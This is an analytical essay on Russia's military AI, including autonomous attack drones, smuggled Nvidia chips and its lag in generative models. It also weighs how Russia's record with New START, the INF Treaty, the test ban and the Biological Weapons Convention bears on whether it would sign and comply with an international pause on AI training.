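CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes the guidance on the Molniya, a small fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood. A person still chooses the target, and the drone follows it as a moving patch that contrasts with its surroundings, without needing to identify it. All mass-produced versions now have this basic guidance, according to CSIS, which drew on Russian Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. Volunteers designed the Molniya in garages, and the state then paid for mass production. An early Molniya cost about $300, compared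 with around $50,000 for the better-known Lancet. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets.

The method often fails. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites a video from January 2024 in which a Lancet locks on to an armoured vehicle, then swerves and hits a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer said in 2025 that the cameras on small drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away. Both armies turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. The institute concluded in June 2025 that neither side was using AI drones at scale. It did not count a drone as fully AI-enabled if a person still had to pick the target, which partly explains the difference from the CSIS account of the Molniya.

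Manufacturers' claims are the weakest evidence. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, has credited it with hitting fast Ukrainian sea drones, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that a human pilot appeared to be flying it. A Lancet operator said in an interview that he could switch on an aid called "Ira" that "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. His account is more credible than the advertising, but it describes help for a pilot who has already chosen a target. The developers of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone, claim that it has a similar ability.

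Another company, Kronshtadt, has promoted swarms of cooperating drones since 2021. CSIS found no sign that the company had used a swarm in combat, and Ukrainian examiners found no advanced onboard computing in the wrecks of Kronshtadt's large Orion drone.

### Drones that choose their own targets

The V2U, a small attack drone that appeared in 2025, is a more serious case because Ukrainian specialists have taken several apart. Ukrainian military intelligence says it can search for and select targets by itself, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Its computer is an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a module made for robots, mounted on a Chinese board. CSIS reports that the drone runs YOLOv5, a freely available program that finds objects in images. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian forces were launching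 30 to 50 V2Us a day in May 2025, in test groups of two to six.

The best evidence of the V2U's autonomy is that the drones the Ukrainians recovered in October and November 2025 had no means of communication. Those recovered in June and July had modems for mobile networks, so an operator could have stayed in contact. Nobody could have chosen a target for the later drones once they were in the air, although someone could have given them a fixed destination before launch. The wrecks also do not show how well the program distinguishes a lorry full of soldiers from a bus. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* cautions that there is probably "a lot of nuance" in the claim that the drone selects its own targets.

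Reports that the drones make decisions as a group are less certain. In May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route, circled over a gathering of vehicles and civilians, and then attacked. CSIS treats this as a decision by the group, but drones recovered a month later still had modems, so a person may have redirected the seven. Coloured markings on the drones' wings may help them recognise one another, though CSIS acknowledges that it inferred this from images.

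The strike in Zaporizhzhia took place on 6 July 2026, during tests of modified Molniyas that ran from May to July. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators could read the object-recognition code on the wrecked drone's unencrypted Jetson Orin. The drone's makers had trained the program to recognise petrol stations, among other things. Ukrainian officials showed damaged guidance units to The New York Times, according to Головне в Україні's *NYT*, a Ukrainian summary of the newspaper's investigation.

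Accounts differ on how much the computer decided. The Ukrainian summary says the computer made the whole decision to attack. Deschide.md's *Cipuri americane NVIDIA, descoperite în rachetele și dronele rusești*, a more detailed Moldovan account, says that operators had set the area or general target and the drone then chose what to hit there, most likely the propane tanks. If so, a person sent the drone to the petrol station and is responsible for that choice. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* calls these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with "fully autonomous targeting", which claims more than the Moldovan account supports. The investigators are also from a country at war with Russia. Still, the drone appears to have made a choice that a pilot made with earlier Molniyas.

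Ukrainian intelligence has found Jetson modules in other weapons, though a module alone is weak evidence that a weapon uses AI. UNITED24 Media's *Russia deploys upgraded Shahed drones with Nvidia AI and Western tech* (2025) reported one in an upgraded Shahed long-range drone. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) describes another in the new S-71 cruise missile, but says only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI.

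### Where the drones' chips come from

CSIS analysed 705 components that could support AI, all taken from recovered drones. Companies headquartered in the United States had made about 57 per cent of the processors and 69 per cent of the memory units. Companies headquartered in China had made less than 9 per cent of all the components, but most restricted electronics have reached Russia through China and Hong Kong since 2022. Nvidia says it does not sell Jetson computers in Russia and cannot trace those resold second-hand.

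Export controls have made these parts harder to buy but have not stopped the supply. A small computer sold to students and start-ups worldwide is easy to smuggle in a suitcase. Governments have a better chance of controlling the chips that train large models, because those chips are much more expensive and a buyer needs thousands of them in one place.

### AI in the nuclear forces

The Kremlin said in December 2025 that the state armaments programme for 2027–2036 would make wide use of new technologies, including AI. It then named strategic nuclear forces first among the programme's priorities, according to TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems*. The Ukrainian analyst Leonid Sokolov, writing for Jamestown, infers from this that Russia will put AI into its nuclear forces. He may be right, but the programme is classified, and the Kremlin's statement can also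 be read as making two separate points, that the programme will use AI somewhere and that nuclear forces are its first priority.

Sokolov also mentions the Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that Russia describes as autonomous. A torpedo that crosses an ocean has to navigate by itself because radio signals barely penetrate seawater, but this does not mean that it decides whether to start a nuclear war. No public evidence shows that Russia has given AI a role in deciding to launch nuclear weapons. A plan to use AI for early warning or communications would still be worrying, because a false alarm could mislead the people who make that decision.

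### How far behind Russia is

In December 2025, the website of a Russian government AI headquarters put Russia three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI, Jamestown reports. Two weeks earlier, Putin had called for a full range of Russian models. The government set up the headquarters in 2023 to oversee how officials carry out AI instructions, and the Higher School of Economics hosts it. The website's writers had little reason to make the government look bad, although they might have hoped that a large gap would attract more money.

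Taken literally, the estimate would put Russia in December 2025 where the United States was between late 2020, a few months after GPT-3 came out, and late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. This understates the AI that Russians can use, because they can download recent Chinese models for free. It is more plausible as an estimate of what Russian developers could build without foreign models and chips. The British company Tortoise Media ranked Russia 31st out of 83 countries in its 2024 Global AI Index, which compares AI investment, innovation and use. The United States and China came first and second.

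The best-known Russian models are Sber's GigaChat and Yandex's Alice AI, which the companies showed to Putin in November 2025. The largest version of GigaChat 3, from the same month, has about 700 billion parameters, slightly more than China's DeepSeek-V3, which came out a year earlier, but size alone is a poor measure of quality. In December 2025 the technology entrepreneur Igor Ashmanov warned Putin's human rights council that officials who relied on superior Western models for daily work would leak state secrets. Even Ashmanov, a leading advocate of digital sovereignty, assumed that officials preferred the foreign models.

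CSIS concludes that Russia is not competing to build the most advanced AI. It says Russian developers and the military mostly adapt models that others have published, including Meta's Llama, France's Mistral and Chinese models. Sber's work is an exception, but the general point is sound. A country can make useful products and even effective weapons this way, but it still depends on the foreign companies that train the models.

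### Chips, money and people

Under its AI strategy, Russia aims to raise its computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops (quintillions of operations a second) to 1 exaflop by 2030. The starting figure matches the combined score of Russia's machines on the 2022 Top500 list, an international ranking of supercomputers. Frontier, a single machine at an American laboratory, scored 1.1 exaflops on the same list that year, slightly more than Russia's 2030 target for the whole country.

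The strategy's figures may leave out much of what Russia has bought since. Indian companies exported servers containing about $300 million worth of Nvidia chips to Russia, some through drug makers, according to 2024 reporting cited by CSIS. If the chips were H100s at the price used earlier, roughly $31,000 each, there would be about 9,600 of them. The American company xAI put 100,000 H100s into one data centre in 2024.

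Russia's chip industry cannot close that gap. It hopes to master 28-nanometre production, a technology from 2011, by 2030, while the best AI chips are already made with 3-nanometre processes. In December 2025 the Russian firm Delta Computers presented the Delta Sprut XL, which it marketed as the country's most powerful AI platform. According to its data sheet, the machine uses Intel processors and up to 20 Nvidia H200s, all of which the United States bans from export to Russia. In May the company's founder said, according to Jamestown, "Unfortunately, for now, we are on foreign chips."

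Money is a further constraint. Companies in Russia invested 123 billion roubles (about $1.5 billion) in AI in 2022, and the strategy sets a target of 850 billion a year (about $11 billion) by 2030. Microsoft alone planned to spend around $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year. In China, Alibaba promised about $53 billion over three years for AI and cloud computing. These figures cover different things. The Russian target includes investment by businesses that only adopt AI, so a narrower comparison would make Russia look even weaker.

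Russia has also lost IT specialists. Digital Development Minister Shadayev said in December 2022 that about 100,000 were abroad. The strategy calls for 15,500 AI graduates a year by 2030, up from 3,048 in 2022, but new graduates cannot immediately replace engineers who have already trained large models. The government's internet restrictions also make AI development harder. Global Voices' *AI warfare triggers Putin* warns that the campaign against foreign traffic could severely limit access to GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers find most of the open software and models they build on.

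### Nuclear power for data centres

Putin considers energy Russia's advantage. In November 2025 he said that Russia planned to build 38 nuclear power units in less than two decades, mainly in the Urals, Siberia and the Far East. Their combined capacity would nearly equal that of all its existing nuclear plants, according to Nuclear Engineering International. He wants to put data centres beside the largest plants and to power others with small land-based or floating reactors where users need fast responses. He also hopes to sell data centres and reactors together abroad.

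Russia's floating nuclear plant at Pevek in the Arctic produces up to 70 megawatts. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the server and cooling, that could power about 50,000 of the chips, five times as many as Russia could have received in the Indian shipments, its largest reported purchase. The main constraint for now is the supply of chips. Power plants that open in the 2030s will help Russian AI only if Russia can buy the chips or learns to make them.

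### What a pause would cost and bring Russia

How much a pause would constrain Russia depends on where negotiators set the limit. If states agreed not to train anything larger than the best existing models, Russia would be unaffected for years, while the leading American and Chinese developers would have to stop at once. The MIRI draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is much lower. The 9,600 H100s in the example above could reach it in about 58 hours if they were all in one place and ran at half their theoretical speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If Sber trained its largest model on as much text as DeepSeek used, that model already exceeds the limit.

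| Agreement | What Russia would give up | What its rivals would give up |
|---|---|---|
| No training beyond the level of the best existing models | Almost nothing until it catches up | Their next generation of models |
| No training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | New Russian models on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 | All training near the scale of their current best models |
| No weapons that choose targets without a person | The V2U, the drones tested in Zaporizhzhia and their successors | Similar weapons, including Ukraine's |

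Limits on training would hardly affect Russia's drones. Training even the largest standard version of YOLOv5 in the usual way takes about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, about 1/500 of the level at which the MIRI draft starts to monitor training. A Jetson module is far too weak to count as a large cluster. Russia could therefore accept a pause and keep building the weapons it now uses in Ukraine.

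A pause in developing more capable AI could bring Russia large benefits. If such AI would give the United States a decisive lead in cyberattacks, intelligence or weapons design, a pause would protect Russia, which cannot afford to match that lead. Under the MIRI draft, Russia could also buy chips legally as a member. Its companies could spend the money on applying existing models, which Putin now says matters most.

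The draft's register of chips would be a problem for Russia. A single Delta Sprut XL with 20 H200s exceeds the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, so its owner would have to move it to a declared site. Washington could also use any serial numbers in the register to trace whoever smuggled the chips. An amnesty for past purchases might solve this, but the United States would have to agree to it. Inspections of military data centres would be harder for Russia to accept, because those centres may hold drone footage and targeting data from the war.

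Russia might do even better if other countries paused AI development and it stayed out of the treaty, because it could use its existing chips to narrow the gap. It would lose less by staying out than most countries would, since it already cannot legally buy the best chips. But the treaty would track new chips from the factory, making them harder to smuggle, and American and Chinese companies would stop publishing better models for Russians to adapt. With a few thousand ageing chips, Russia might catch up with the models of 2024, but it probably could not get much further.

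### Bargain or trap

CSIS's findings suggest that a pause would favour Russia. If Russia's AI programme consists mostly of applications and drones, a limit on very large training runs would restrict its competitors and leave its own work largely alone. A government that expected to remain several years behind would also want those ahead to stop as soon as possible.

Sokolov's analysis suggests the opposite, although he writes about sovereignty and not about a pause. He argues that Putin sees domestically produced AI as the only way to avoid Western technological hegemony and meddling. On this view, Putin values Russian models because they are Russian, even if they are mediocre, and would see a treaty that locked Russia into an inferior position for decades as a trap.

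Both views fit Russia's actions so far, because it funds its own models and adapts foreign ones. On material grounds alone, the case for a bargain is stronger if the limit is near the level of the best existing models and Russia gets access to chips, and it weakens as the limit falls and inspections grow stricter.

Future spending would help show which view is closer to Putin's own. If the updated strategy funds large training clusters and Sber keeps building models from scratch, Putin still hopes to catch up, and a pause would end that hope. If the money goes to adoption and Sber begins to build on Chinese models, he has less to lose from a pause. A training limit would not affect the army's future weapons today, but it would if the army began to rely on large language models for planning and intelligence.

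Russia's demands in a negotiation would be even more informative. A government that wanted the bargain would negotiate over the level of the limit and the supply of chips, and might offer to declare its civilian data centres early, while one that feared the trap would object to the register and the inspectors whatever the limit was. But Russia might object to inspections in either case to protect its military secrets, so its response to a generous limit with legal access to chips would be a better test than its view of inspections.

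## Russia's record with arms-control agreements

Russia's record with arms-control agreements is the closest evidence there is on whether it would sign an AI pause and accept inspection, the two highest degrees of endorsement. Moscow has let American inspectors onto its nuclear missile bases for years at a time, so military secrecy does not always rule out inspection. It also joined the ban on biological weapons, which had no inspectors, and broke it on an enormous scale. Putin is responsible for only part of this record, since Soviet governments joined that ban and signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. He ratified the nuclear test ban in his first months as president and in 2021 agreed to extend New START, the last treaty that limited Russian and American nuclear weapons.

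### New START

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, when Putin was prime minister. Each country could deploy 1,550 strategic warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and could have 800 launchers and bombers in all, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Russia gave up little under the treaty. When it took effect in February 2011, Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads and 521 deployed missiles and bombers, so it already met both deployment limits, while the United States had to make cuts. Russia could also replace old missiles with new ones.

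The verification was thorough. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts could cover to hide their design. Every missile had its own identifier, and Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the Votkinsk factory so that American satellites could follow it. As late as 2020, the US government found Russia in full compliance, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group.

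Inspections under the New START treaty stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to restart them. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies were openly seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). But he promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits.

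He may not have fully kept that promise. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia's final declaration, in September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expresses high confidence that Russia did not engage in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, but says it may have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number" for part of the year. Without inspections, Washington could not determine whether Russia had done so.

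Russia blames the United States for the suspension. *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) cites the Biden administration's hostility and American missile defence, which it says upset the treaty's balance between offensive and defensive weapons. The treaty's preamble mentions a link between the two, but it also says that the defences of the time did not undermine the treaty, and no article limits American missile-defence programmes. The war in Ukraine explains the timing of the suspension much better.

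On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. He warned that American interceptors in space could void the offer, according to the Kremlin's *Meeting with permanent members of the Security Council* (2025). He did not offer to bring back inspections or data exchanges. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Trump called the proposal a "good idea" but never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

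The next day, US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno explained why Washington had let New START expire. The treaty covered no Chinese weapons, none of Russia's thousands of shorter-range nuclear weapons and neither of two new Russian systems, the Poseidon torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). Russia responds that Britain and France should take part if China does, Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports.

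Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect New START's old limits for as long as the United States did. His pledge is some evidence of restraint, because Russia could have exceeded the limits. Liang reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of the treaty, warned senators that Russia might load extra warheads onto its missiles faster than the United States could.

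Six months after the expiry, a source told Kommersant that the two governments were holding no talks on the subject. On 19 November Putin, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) contains no limits or timetable and does not mention AI. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

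### The INF Treaty and the missile moratorium

New START required Russia to give up little, but the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the Soviet Union to give up a great deal. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted the imbalance because American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could hit Soviet territory within minutes. In early 1987 he also stopped insisting that the missiles be negotiated together with American missile defence. His talks with Ronald Reagan in Reykjavik had broken down over missile defence in 1986, as Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recounts.

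Each side inspected the other's bases, and American monitors lived beside the Votkinsk factory to check what left it. Both arrangements ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. American officials believe Russia began testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, later that decade. By their account, Russian engineers tested it at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some missiles, and at short range from a mobile one, so that neither test would reveal the violation. Washington made the accusation public in 2014. Moscow denied for more than three years that it had any such missile, then acknowledged the 9M729 but said its range was only 480 kilometres.

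Russia replied that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire cruise missiles. The objection had some merit, because the Federation of American Scientists notes that sixteen days after the treaty ended in August 2019, the United States used the same type of launcher to test a missile that would have violated it. But the launchers in Romania were publicly known, whereas Russia had hidden its missile. Putin had also complained since 2007 that the treaty bound only Russia and the United States while countries such as India, Iran and Pakistan built the missiles it banned.

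After the American withdrawal, Putin promised not to deploy such missiles in any region unless the United States did so first. In 2020 he proposed mutual inspections of Russian sites in Kaliningrad and American launchers in Europe. NATO dismissed the moratorium, arguing that Russia had already deployed the 9M729. Russia ended it in August 2025, and Putin called this a "forced move" in response to similar Western weapons in Europe and Asia, according to the Kremlin. The West had deployed such weapons, but Russia had fired an intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro more than eight months before it ended the moratorium.

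### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids every nuclear explosion. Russia ratified it in 2000, which required little change because Moscow had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1990. More than 300 monitoring stations, most of them already working, are designed to detect explosions around the world. On-site inspections can begin only once the treaty is in force, which requires ratification by 44 listed states. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and China has signed but not ratified it.

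In November 2023 Putin withdrew Russia's ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, saying he was mirroring the United States, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it. Russia remained a signatory, kept its monitoring stations running and promised not to test unless the United States did. Putin wanted the same legal status as the United States, but he had tolerated the difference for 23 years, so that wish does not explain the timing. He was more likely using the treaty to put pressure on the West over Ukraine.

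DiNanno repeated an American charge that Russia has broken the ban by carrying out supercritical tests, in which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, even if only briefly. Russia denies this. Seismic monitoring is excellent at detecting large tests but poor at detecting very small ones.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Soviet Union cheated most seriously on the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, making and stockpiling such weapons. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

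Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, Moscow expanded its germ-weapons programme and hid much of it in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people to work on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the real scale of the programme only from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director who defected in 1989.

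Richard Nixon had given up the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. A treaty with good inspections might have corrected that belief. Such suspicion would also threaten a pause in AI development, since the Kremlin already believes that other states are turning AI into a weapon.

Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and agreed to visits by British and American experts. They saw some civilian sites, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories to them. The United States is partly to blame for the lack of inspections since then, because in 2001 it rejected a draft protocol that would have created them. It argued that inspections would miss cheating and expose companies' secrets.

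### When Moscow has accepted limits

| Condition | New START | INF Treaty | Test ban | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity with the United States | Yes | Moscow had more missiles, but the American ones threatened it more | Yes | The United States had already given up its programme |
| Equal status | Yes | Yes | Equal terms, but only Russia ratified | Yes |
| Verification | 18 inspections a year until 2020 | Inspectors until 2001 | Sensors, no inspections yet | None |
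| Cost to programmes under way | Low | High | Low | High, had Moscow complied |
| Link to other disputes | Missile defence, then Ukraine | Missile defence, until Gorbachev dropped it | American failure to ratify, then Ukraine | No clear link |

Moscow has insisted on equal terms more consistently than on anything else, and they appear in every column. Signing was easier when Moscow had little to give up, but this was not essential, since Gorbachev destroyed a whole class of missiles to remove a threat that worried him more. Whether Moscow tied arms control to other disputes depended on politics. Gorbachev dropped such a link because he wanted a treaty. Putin later introduced one to punish Washington over Ukraine.

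Russian officials tend to trace the decline of arms control to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002. The 1972 treaty limited missile defences so that neither side could hope to strike first and then shoot down the missiles fired in retaliation. In 2018 Putin presented a series of new nuclear weapons, including the Poseidon, as Russia's answer to the withdrawal. Western officials mostly blame the decline on Russian violations and the invasion of Ukraine.

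Moscow has a real grievance. The American withdrawal was lawful, but it ended a limit that Russia valued and showed that Washington would drop a treaty it no longer found useful. The withdrawal explains Russia's new weapons better than it explains the 9M729 or the end of inspections two decades later. Putin's conduct at the time also weakens the Russian account. He called the withdrawal a mistake but stayed in the existing strategic arms treaty, START I, and in 2002 signed another treaty to reduce warheads. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, that treaty had no verification mechanism of its own.

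### How far the comparison with AI holds

The ABM Treaty may be the best precedent for a pause, because it limited a technology in which Moscow expected to fall behind. In 1967, when the Soviet Union was building a missile defence system around Moscow and the United States had not yet started on its own, Premier Alexei Kosygin rejected an American proposal to limit such systems. The Soviet Union changed its mind after Washington began work on a more advanced system. The treaty let it keep the defences around Moscow, and each side checked the other's compliance by satellite, without inspectors. If Putin came to fear American AI as his predecessors feared American missile defence, he might accept a similar bargain.

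But the Soviet Union was adding long-range missiles quickly, and in return it could offer the limit on them that the Americans wanted. Russia has no AI programme that Washington is equally anxious to stop. To get good terms, it would have to bargain with something else, such as nuclear weapons or the war in Ukraine, and a pause would then depend on disputes that have already ruined other agreements.

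Training runs are also much harder to count than missiles. New START covered a few hundred large objects on each side. A training run happens inside a building, and a developer can divide it among several. The chips are easier to count, and the MIRI draft's register treats them much as New START treated missiles, but Nvidia sells millions of AI chips a year. Inspectors would also need an equivalent of the warhead covers, a way to measure the amount of training without seeing the model or the data. Engineers have proposed methods, but no treaty has yet relied on one.

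Small violations would matter more in an AI agreement than in a nuclear one. Ten extra warheads change little between countries that have more than 1,500 each, but a single forbidden training run could produce the most capable model in the world, which its owner could copy in an afternoon.

Governments can license and inspect the private companies that lead in AI, so the contrast with state-owned missiles matters less than it seems. International inspectors already visit private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Dual use is a harder problem, because a data centre, like a vaccine factory, can do both permitted and forbidden work. In this respect AI is closer to biology, where Moscow's arms-control record is worst, than to missiles.

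### What the record suggests about signing

Russia's past practice suggests that it could sign an AI pause treaty if the treaty bound the United States on the same terms and set limits above what Russia can build. New START met both conditions. A treaty with a limit near the level of the best existing models would also meet them, but the MIRI draft would not. Putin's old complaint about the INF Treaty suggests that he would also want every capable country included.

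Yet Russia has not signed a new nuclear arms treaty with the United States since 2010. Putin has preferred promises that he can take back, such as the 2019 missile moratorium, the 2023 pledge to keep to New START's limits and the 2025 offer to keep observing them. Each depended on American behaviour, and only the moratorium came with an offer of inspections, made a year later. If he ever supported a pause in AI development, he might well begin the same way, by promising that Russia would not train models above some level while the Americans and Chinese held back. He would give up little by making such a promise. It would be more useful than a speech, because others could hold him to a specific limit, but much less useful than a treaty.

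Washington might not want even that. In 1991 and 1992, American and Russian leaders promised to cut their short-range nuclear weapons without any verification. DiNanno exaggerates when he says that Russia ignored its promise, since most outside estimates show that its stock of these weapons fell by thousands. But nobody could verify the cuts, and 34 years later the dispute over them was one of Washington's reasons for not prolonging New START's limits.

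### What the record suggests about compliance

Moscow has complied best with arms-control agreements when inspectors could count weapons. It destroyed its INF missiles while inspectors watched, and it met New START's limits while inspections lasted. If the American account is right, it built the 9M729 after INF inspections had ended. Its largest illegal programme, which developed biological weapons, violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which never had inspections. Inspections may not fully explain this record, since relations with the West also worsened over the same years and an inspector at a missile base would not have seen a test flight elsewhere. But the pattern is consistent enough that an AI pause treaty should not rely on Russia's word in place of inspections.

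International inspectors can confirm that a state has destroyed the weapons it declared, but they may not know about those it left off the list. Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons under international supervision in 2017. Less than a year later, according to the British government, Russian military intelligence officers used a nerve agent in Salisbury. The AI equivalent of an undeclared weapons stockpile would be an undeclared data centre, so the MIRI draft provides for inspections of suspected hidden sites.

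Detection has also been slow. About six years passed between the first suspected tests of the 9M729 and the public accusation, and the West took well over a decade to understand Biopreparat. Six years of undetected AI training could defeat the purpose of a pause.

When relations broke down over Ukraine, Putin ended verification but kept, or nearly kept, to the limits. He could do the same with an AI pause, sending the inspectors home while insisting that Russia was still obeying the rules. The other members would then need ways to check compliance without his permission, such as tracking chip sales and monitoring power use by satellite. They would at least have time to respond, because Russia would need many more chips to overtake the American and Chinese companies and would struggle to buy them in secret.
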